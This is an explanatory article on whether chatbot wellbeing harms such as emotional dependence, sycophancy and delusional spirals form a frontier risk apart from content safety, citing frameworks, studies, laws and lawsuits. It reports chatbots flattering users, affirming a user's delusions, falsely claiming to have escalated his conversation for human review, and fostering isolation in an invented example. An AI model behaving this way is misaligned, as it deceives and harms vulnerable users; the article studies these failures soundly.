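# Wellbeing risks of generative AI and whether they are a frontier risk separate from content safety

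## What counts as content safety, a frontier risk and a wellbeing risk

In the debate over generative AI, wellbeing risk is the risk that interacting with an AI system harms the user's mental health, relationships, judgement or independence. The systems are mostly chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them about code and recipes, and also about divorces, diagnoses and family quarrels. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international bodies, states that at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

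Some users have grown dependent on a chatbot or changed their beliefs after talking to one, and some have developed delusions during long conversations. People disagree about how to classify these harms. AI developers already do content safety, which stops a model from producing forbidden outputs, and they run separate programmes for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some people want wellbeing risks to be their own category alongside those severe dangers. Others would leave them to ordinary product safety or treat them as a form of manipulation, and sceptics think the benefits are large and the alarm premature. All of these positions use a few terms that are easily confused.

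### Content safety

Content safety means preventing a model from producing outputs that a written policy forbids, usually by judging one message or response at a time. OpenAI's usage policies (2025) prohibit, among other things, scams, dangerous challenges for minors, and the promotion of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Classifiers, separate programs that run alongside the model, then assess text, images and audio in real time and help block violations.

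The model itself also learns the policy during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty update, explains that the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings depend on whether a response is safe, correct and helpful, and on whether users like it.

Testing before release also follows the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure. This is the share of responses and actions that the safety policies do not disallow, so a response that harms somebody can still count as safe if no written rule covers it. OpenAI runs these tests on hard, realistic conversations without the surrounding classifiers, and checks separately that the model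 does not refuse harmless requests.

Content safety at OpenAI, the largest chatbot company, now covers more than single messages, at least for self-harm and violence. OpenAI has acknowledged that safety training may degrade over a long exchange. ChatGPT might point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. For Astra, OpenAI tested conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends, and it has added a safeguard that gathers warning signs across several conversations.

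### Frontier risk

A frontier risk is a risk of severe harm that arises from, or grows with, the capabilities of the most advanced AI models. Developers manage these risks through frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules that set out which severe risks the developer tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a framework, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

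A developer starts with a threat model, which describes how a capability could lead to disaster and through whose actions, and uses it to set a capability threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so, called a critical capability level. "Early warning" tests measure how close a model is to that level, and Google sets an alert threshold meant to be triggered before the model reaches it. A model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level before Google releases it.

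OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release. Critical means a qualitatively new kind of threat, and requires safeguards even during development. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Severity is one of five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it this way.

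These rules can delay a product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build attacks on them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the protections. Anthropic's original policy made a stronger written commitment. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, it committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level; Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

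Frameworks like these have also served as a basis for law in California, New York and the European Union, so a risk that is added to them may gain legal weight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, sets a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Its categories are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest of these to wellbeing risk, but OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference, and Google likewise defines it by misuse that could cause large-scale harm. Neither company lists a user's attachment to a chatbot, though Google notes that its other responsibility practices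 address risks outside the framework.

### Wellbeing risk

Many of these safeguards assume a malicious user. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by such a user, although it also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Wellbeing risks usually involve no malicious user. The person in danger is the user, who may not have asked for anything that a policy forbids.

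Emotional dependence is attachment to a chatbot that the user finds hard to control and that damages other parts of life. OpenAI calls it emotional reliance. The company's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes signs that include exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user likes talking to AI systems more than to real people. That preference becomes dependence when, for example, the user has also stopped answering friends, is losing sleep to the conversations and has tried without success to cut down.

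Cognitive influence is a change in a user's beliefs, reasoning or skills caused by interacting with an AI system. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions moved toward those the model suggested. Nobody has to intend this effect, and the writer may never notice it. The influence can also be beneficial, as when a chatbot talks someone out of a false belief. It counts as a wellbeing risk when it weakens a person's judgement or independence.

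Psychological harm covers new or worsening mental illness and acute distress. The example that has drawn most attention is delusions that begin or worsen during chatbot use, often called "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. In another of OpenAI's samples, a frightened user many messages into a conversation believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. OpenAI wants the model to take the fear seriously and state plainly that no aircraft can do this. Agreeing with the user could entrench the belief. Whether chatbots cause such illness, or the people affected were mostly ill already, is a separate question. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition.

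Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users without good reason, can contribute to all of these harms, because an adviser who always agrees is pleasant to return to but poor at catching mistakes.

The kind of product also matters. A companion chatbot is one designed or marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some have tens of millions of active users, according to Bengio and colleagues. But in a survey of 404 regular users that they reproduce, fun and curiosity were more common reasons for continuing than wanting company. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is meant for any task, and its maker may discourage romance. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with users it believes to be under 18, and not to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with anyone.

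The distinction between companion and non-companion systems describes what a product is for, which isn't always how people use it. Bengio and colleagues note research in which users accidentally formed relationships with non-companion systems through conversations that began as work. A companion chatbot can also hold someone's attention every evening without running on one of the most advanced models, so a frontier risk framework whose thresholds track only the most capable models could miss it.

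### An invented conversation

In an invented exchange, a man who has just moved to a new city for work tells a general-purpose chatbot late on a Sunday that his sister has again forgotten to call him back. The chatbot says that it makes sense to feel hurt and that he deserves people who show up for him. On Wednesday he mentions that some colleagues have invited him to a quiz night and that he is tired. The chatbot replies that rest is a perfectly good choice and that he doesn't owe anyone his evenings, then offers him a few quiz questions in the chat instead.

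The following week his sister does ring, and tells him he has become distant. The chatbot writes, "That sounds like a lot of pressure to put on you. It's okay to take some space." When he tells the chatbot that it is the only one who really listens, it says it is glad he feels heard and reminds him that he can come back whenever he likes. A month later he reports that he has muted the family group chat and feels calmer, and the chatbot congratulates him on protecting his peace.

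A friend or a self-help book might have offered any one of those replies. None contains a threat, a dangerous instruction or a mention of self-harm, and none tells the man to cut anyone off, so a filter that checks each reply separately would find nothing to block. But whenever he had a choice, the chatbot endorsed the option that left him with less human contact and more time with the chatbot, and it never asked what his sister had actually said. OpenAI acknowledges that a single message may seem harmless while the pattern over a long conversation suggests something more concerning. Searching the transcript for hidden intent would not help, because the man has none. A reviewer would need the whole conversation and a rule against fostering isolation, and would still have to decide whether a tired man who skips a quiz night is being isolated or just resting.

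### From ELIZA to baseline safety testing

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. People believed it understood them and confided in it, and Weizenbaum later wrote that even brief exposure to such a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. People can therefore become attached to a program that is not advanced, though ELIZA's example does not show whether the danger grows as models improve. The modern argument took shape in spring 2025. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that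 it supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

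OpenAI promised afterwards to test for sycophancy and to treat problems of model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It later acknowledged that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its baseline safety testing, which already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI runs these standard tests on every release, outside the thresholds of its frontier framework. It made the change with its next model, GPT-5.1. OpenAI treated the new test as a content-safety test, listing it under "Disallowed Content", and the test checks whether a response breaks the policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The October announcement gave no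 score that would delay a release and added nothing to the tracked categories of the Preparedness Framework.

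## The case for a separate category of frontier risk

Supporters of a separate category think that tests for emotional reliance belong outside content safety. They want developers to treat wellbeing risks as they treat cyberattacks, with a threat model, tests that give early warning, and safeguards that a model needs before release. The strongest version of their argument has five premises:

1. The harm develops over a conversation or a relationship, so filters that judge single outputs miss it.
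2. There is often no attacker. The user is the person harmed, and may want the behaviour that does the harm.
3. The risk may grow as models become more capable and gain memory, voice and personalisation.
4. Developers train models on users' approval and engagement, which rewards the behaviour. That makes it a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.
5. So many people use chatbots that even a low rate of harm affects a large number of them.

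If all five claims hold, filters on single outputs are unsuited to this risk, and rules against misuse do not help because nobody is misusing the system. The risk would be a frontier risk, and not just a fault of chatbots in general, because it grows with capability. It would also be severe enough for frontier frameworks because so many people use these systems. The claims come from different writers, most of whom ask for something more modest than a new category in a frontier framework.

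### Calls to widen AI safety

Engineers in system safety, a discipline that developed around nuclear plants and aircraft, have traditionally counted only physical damage as harm. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they also count psychological harm when they assess AI systems. An engineer may already worry about a pilot struggling with a cluttered cockpit display, but mainly because the plane could crash. Under the proposal, psychological suffering would count as a harm in itself. The group, mostly from the University of York, cites social media as a precedent. Concern about its psychological effects helped produce Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological".

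Their definition of psychological harm covers any emotional or mental suffering or distress, from passing frustration to a worsened mental illness. A chatbot isn't unsafe just because it frustrates people, since the assessor still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable given the likelihood and severity of the harm. To show how this might work, Fearnley and colleagues draw a bow-tie diagram. An undesired event goes in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and the engineer adds controls that could prevent the event or limit the damage. Their example is a chatbot producing toxic content, which more adversarial testing might prevent. That event happens at an identifiable moment, but growing dependence on a chatbot doesn't, so the diagram would need a substitute, such as a pattern of use that crosses a set limit.

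Some supporters of a separate category exclude systemic harms, such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. Those harms depend on politics and economics as well as on the model, and testers cannot assess them from a model's outputs. Such a category would cover a user who falls ill but not a slow weakening of social ties across a population, which greatly worries some other supporters.

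*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that AI developers and researchers neglect two risks, deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop practising once AI does the work) and addiction to chatbots. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documentation of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025, and found that developers gave both risks far less attention than hate speech, illegal content or weapons. They also searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety and ten with threats to cognition or mental health. Two were about addiction and none about deskilling.

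The search used keywords in titles and abstracts, so it may have missed relevant work that goes by another name, such as research on sycophancy. A shortage of papers also shows only that researchers have paid little attention to the danger, which could still be small. Chalkidis and Søgaard's explanation for the shortage is more useful, though they admit that it rests heavily on their own perception. They suggest that companies attend first to what the law requires and what makes customers comfortable. Reviewers can recognise a violent image on sight, but dependence may only become visible across many dialogues, so it is harder to measure and takes longer to yield a publishable result. Academic researchers, short of money and computing power, tend to follow the industry's choice of problems.

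### The Allan Brooks transcripts

The most closely studied case of a long conversation going wrong is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto. As Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues recount, Brooks had no psychiatric history and began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world. He asked repeatedly whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that it was.

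This happened in May 2025, after OpenAI had begun to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Brooks later gave the transcripts, more than a million words long, to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. It treated signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency.

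The delusion lasted about three weeks. Brooks broke out of it with the help of a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). He had not spent those weeks talking to Gemini, so the episode does not show that it is the safer product.

Brooks then tried to report what had happened and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he questioned this, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review and cannot tell whether an automatic flag exists.

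He also wrote to OpenAI's support team, offering full transcripts and describing a severe psychological impact. After an automated screening message, support replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. Brooks answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. Support then told him that chatbots can produce false statements and suggested that he give bad responses a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and again got no answer that addressed the details.

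Adler ran the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built and released in March 2025 to study emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT. The news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* says that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline from ordinary conversations, because a chatbot helping with a recipe also agrees most of the time. Still, OpenAI had tools that could have flagged this conversation to a reviewer while it was going on, though Futurism notes that the company had not said whether it used them.

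### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Adler's result complicates the first premise. The classifiers scored individual messages and flagged most of them, so a check on single messages could have picked up something. But no sensible policy forbids a chatbot to agree with its user. The warning sign was repeated agreement as the claims grew wilder, which a monitoring system can detect only by counting across the conversation. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes similar "delusional spirals" in a study of 19 real conversations, in which chatbots amplified distorted beliefs and some users went on to take dangerous actions.

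Other psychological harms come from a single reply. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, surveyed 283 people who had experience of mental health problems and had suffered a negative psychological effect from a chatbot. The team used 290 incidents to build a taxonomy of 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts, meaning user circumstances that shape the effect. One participant asked about the symptoms and causes of genetic diseases and got distressing personal material about patients. Another reported that a chatbot had offered potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder. A filter could in principle catch either reply, but in the second case it would need information about the eating disorder, since the same diet plan might be harmless to somebody else.

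About half of the incidents interfered with daily activities, and in 7.6% the effects lasted up to a year or longer. Chandra and colleagues recruited only people who had had a bad experience, so these figures measure how severe such experiences can be but not how common they are.

Developers can also widen their filters to include earlier messages. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes using a large language model to check every user message and reply, together with all the preceding dialogue, for signs that the user is treating the chatbot as a companion in a real relationship. This was a feasibility study, but OpenAI already gathers warning signs across conversations when it looks for self-harm and violence. The first premise is therefore a good objection to filters that judge one message at a time, but a weaker reason for a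 separate category, because a company could accept it completely and respond by building a better content-safety system.

### Users who want the behaviour

Safeguards against misuse let a developer stop people who intend harm, for example by refusing to help someone plan a cyberattack or by closing their account. Brooks had no harmful plan, and refusing to discuss mathematics with him would have been absurd.

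It is less clear whether he wanted what he got. He kept asking for confirmation, and may have enjoyed the agreement. But at one point he asked ChatGPT whether it was just hyping him up, which suggests he wanted the truth. He could have wanted reassurance that evening and a correct answer in the longer run, and ChatGPT gave him the reassurance. Treating his continued use as consent would ignore his request for an honest answer.

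Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues address this problem in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). Alignment research often treats a person's preferences as fixed targets for the model to learn and serve. In a long relationship with a chatbot, those preferences change, partly because of what the chatbot does. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for the question of how a system should behave in a relationship it is helping to shape. If, over six months, a user comes to prefer the chatbot's company, they will rate it highly, but the rating cannot show whether the change was good for them.

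A risk can belong in a frontier framework even if it involves no attacker. OpenAI's governance framework already covers loss of control over a model, which doesn't require a malicious user either. But the absence of an attacker isn't a reason to include a risk, since a badly made ladder can also injure its owner without anyone intending harm. It mostly affects the choice of safeguards. When there is no attacker, a developer has to change how the model behaves with ordinary users, including those who would object to the change.

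### Stronger models

The argument needs its third premise more than any other, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Some early research supported treating these risks as a separate category. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models short biographies that made invented users' views obvious, then asked questions on which people disagree. Larger models were more likely to give the answer the user would prefer, and training on human feedback did not remove the tendency, though the models tested are now very old.

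Newer evidence suggests that wellbeing risks depend more on training than on raw capability. OpenAI presented GPT-5, released in August 2025, as less sycophantic than the weaker GPT-4o. Two months later it updated GPT-5. On a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's automated tests scored the updated version at 97% compliance with company policy, compared with 50% for the previous version. Both were GPT-5, so a jump in general capability is unlikely to explain the improvement. Similarly, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more flattering without making it a new generation.

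OpenAI wrote the policy, designed the test and reported the score. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. But even if the true improvement was much smaller than reported, these results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that stronger models are worse.

Greater capability could still increase the risk in another way, because a stronger model can give better reasons for whatever it asserts. When it goes along with a false belief, the user has more trouble spotting the error. But it is also better able to notice that a supposed mathematical discovery is nonsense. Which effect is larger probably depends on how its developer has trained it to respond to users' mistakes.

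Memory, voice and personalisation do not require a frontier model, because a company can add them to a modest one. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, the researcher Zak Stein argues that social media competed for people's attention and that companion chatbots now exploit attachment, the system through which people bond with one another. He says this gives AI companies "a backdoor into the human mind". If he is right, the danger comes from features such as remembering a user's childhood and answering in a warm voice, however advanced the model is. A framework could set a threshold for these features, but the category would then no longer be about frontier capability.

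### Approval as a training signal

The fourth premise is that the ratings developers use to train chatbots do not reflect harm that appears three months later, because people give those ratings during or just after an exchange.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google Research and Google DeepMind (2026) call this narrow focus on immediate preference "alignment myopia". They group the possible harms by whether they affect thinking, relationships, emotions, or a person's sense of identity and agency. In each area, they pair an immediate benefit with a harm that may follow. Someone anxious about a conflict with a friend can rehearse the conversation with a chatbot and feel better prepared. But if the chatbot always takes the user's side, the user may feel less responsible for the quarrel and less willing to repair it. They also cite a year-long study in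 which cancer specialists became more productive with AI while their expertise gradually eroded. The person rating a response experiences the benefit right away but would have to guess at the later harm.

Kirk and colleagues describe a related failure that they call social reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In the social version, a chatbot's warmth, flattery or other relational cues earn it good ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's wellbeing. This can happen without any intent on the model's part, because training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score.

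The GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, is a well-documented instance. It doesn't establish the much broader claims that writers often make, such as the statement in a Psychiatric Times article (2025) that maximising engagement has been the highest priority in the programming of all large language models. A thumbs-up records approval of a reply, not time spent in the app, and OpenAI also rewarded replies for being correct and safe.

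The difference affects whether "alignment failure" is the right name. OpenAI did not want the flattering model and withdrew it within days, so that was an alignment failure in the usual sense. If a company deliberately trained a companion chatbot to keep lonely people talking, and the training worked, the chatbot would be doing what its maker intended. Better alignment techniques would not help those users, because the fault would lie in the company's aims. Peoples, a physician, told Futurism that regulation has to come from outside and apply to all companies equally, since none of them wants to be the first to give up an advantage.

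Denton and colleagues write that training is not the only cause of the harms they list, and they cite research in which AI companions improved long-term wellbeing for people who already had moderate social networks. They propose training for longer-term wellbeing, which a developer could do without changing its frontier framework. The developer would need to measure how users fare over months and decide how far a chatbot should act on a view of someone's long-term good that the person doesn't share.

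### Low rates and large numbers

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The estimate is based on signs in conversations and does not show what caused them. Many of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful.

*"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the cases that clinicians linked to chatbots involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Chatbots that validate distorted beliefs may be especially dangerous to people at that stage. But because chatbot use is so common, it is also possible that people who were about to fall ill anyway had started discussing their strange new ideas with one.

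Some researchers and campaigners think the numbers already justify urgent action. The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. It appears to be the group that Stein founded and Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, helped launch that February as the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, and put researchers in working groups with campaigners, journalists and funders. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the event, said, "We are in a public health emergency." Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at Chapel Hill and one of the conveners, had surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one state and found that roughly two to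 four in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

A preference does not in itself show harm, and the coalition's evidence is still early. The coalition invites adults to submit anonymous accounts of how prolonged interaction with AI changed them or somebody they know. These accounts can reveal harms that nobody had thought to test for, but they cannot show how common those harms are, because people who were harmed have more reason to write in. According to Fairplay, the coalition's aims include safer design, better public policy and help for clinicians in recognising and treating AI-related conditions. This is a public health programme, and it could go ahead even if no developer changed its list of frontier risks.

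Frontier frameworks also measure harm in ways that poorly suit wellbeing risks. OpenAI's governance framework bases its threshold on deaths in a single incident. Chatbot users are harmed one at a time, in separate conversations, so the harm would never reach that threshold, however large the total. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm leaves more room for adding cases together. A wellbeing category would need its own unit, perhaps the number of users per million who come to serious harm in a year. To set a threshold in that unit, a developer would have to estimate how many of those users would have come to harm anyway.

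## The case for treating these harms as ordinary product safety

People who would keep wellbeing risks out of frontier frameworks want to reserve those frameworks for catastrophes. They think courts and ordinary regulators should handle harm from chatbots as they handle harm from other products. A company that harms individual customers would be subject to product liability, consumer protection and child-safety law, and to its own published policies. Courts often have to decide whether a product injured somebody who might have come to harm anyway, and they could do the same for chatbots.

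OpenAI's lobbying separates frontier safety from youth safety. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) describes frontier safety as a matter of national security and public safety, with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as the main examples, and calls for a federal body to test the most capable models. Youth safety has a separate heading and different tools, including age checks, parental controls, crisis protocols and independent audits. The agenda has no separate heading for psychological harm to adults.

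There are practical reasons to handle wellbeing harms separately from frontier risks. Product law applies to a companion app even if the model behind it is not very capable. It also allows courts to compensate injured people, which a frontier framework can't do. The specialists who test whether a model could help build a pathogen are unlikely to know how it should answer a frightened teenager.

The choice of category could affect which state laws remain in force. OpenAI supports a comprehensive federal framework that would override state laws on the frontier risks it covers. If Congress counted wellbeing among those risks, the framework might displace the state chatbot laws that now protect users.

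### Concept creep

Some critics object to stretching the word "safety" at all. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. A concept creeps vertically when it takes in milder cases and horizontally when it takes in new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, bullying meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against someone less powerful. It later came to include unintentional or single acts, as well as behaviour by adults at work and by people online.

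In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that AI safety has widened to include both new kinds of harm and less severe ones. Fearnley also helped write the York proposal that system safety should count psychological harm, but in this paper the two take no position on whether the widening is good. They quote several critics, including the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the US agency for physical safety at work also having to prevent discrimination and layoffs. An AI safety team with a similarly broad remit might lose sight of its most urgent work, and its company could advertise progress on the easier problems as progress on safety.

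But a wider concept of safety can make people more precise. Engineers in many industries write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safe" could refer to several kinds of harm, the developer has to specify which ones it considered, who might suffer them and what trade-offs it made. Fearnley and Habli also think that a broader assessment could reveal how different risks interact.

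The objection works better against mild harms than against serious illness. The traditional engineering definition of safety that Fearnley and Habli use as their baseline already includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, so a chatbot that helped bring on a psychotic episode would be unsafe under it. Calling a chatbot unsafe because it left people slightly lonelier would stretch the word. Fearnley and Habli also count existential risk from AI as an example of creep, so anyone who uses the argument to keep wellbeing out of frontier frameworks has to explain why loss of control over a model may stay in. A better argument would be about priorities, since a company can call both problems "safety" and still give them separate teams and rules.

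### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 was the first American companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 13 October 2025. *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. This definition could cover ChatGPT, even though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help.

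Most of the duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also publish and follow a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

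Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Daily Journal notes that the law has no civil penalties, so enforcement depends heavily on these lawsuits. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This figure will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress or if the software gets better at detecting distress. It also doesn't show what happened to users after the referral.

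California has since gone further for children. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, operators must also assess risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit. The audit reports stay confidential, but the state's attorney general will publish an annual report about them from 2028. Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and children or their parents can sue.

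OpenAI supported the bill. In a letter to Newsom, it argued that AI is not social media and praised legislators for preserving useful features, including responsible uses of memory. Memory may also deepen a user's attachment, so it matters which uses count as responsible. Adam's parents thanked the bill's sponsors in a statement that the California State Senate published. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that shortly before the bill passed, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue.

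New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and covers adults as well as children. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so enforcement doesn't depend on injured users suing.

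In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, providers would have to assess how dependent their users had become and intervene when a user showed signs of addiction or extreme distress. A person would take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide, and users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. The draft deals directly with dependence, which the American laws barely address. But to judge every user's emotional state, a company must closely monitor very private conversations.

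Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate provision covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

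Fearnley and Habli cite Article 5 as evidence that safety now includes milder psychological harm. But they quote an earlier draft, which referred to "physical or psychological harm". The final text requires significant harm, so it supports their point less strongly. The ban also fits sycophancy poorly. A developer may have rewarded pleasant answers without intending to manipulate anyone, and a regulator would still have to show that the flattery led the user to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

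### The lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the radio station KPUG, she alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective designs or missing warnings. She also sued Google, which had ties to the company.

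Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined at that stage to treat the output as protected speech and allowed most of the claims to proceed. She let the product liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had contributed to Sewell's death.

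The judge's distinction between design and ideas fits well with wellbeing risks. A plaintiff can object that a chatbot imitates a human partner, or that it doesn't check users' ages, without identifying a sentence the chatbot should never have produced. However, this was an early ruling by a single trial judge, and other courts need not follow it.

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco for negligence, product liability and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

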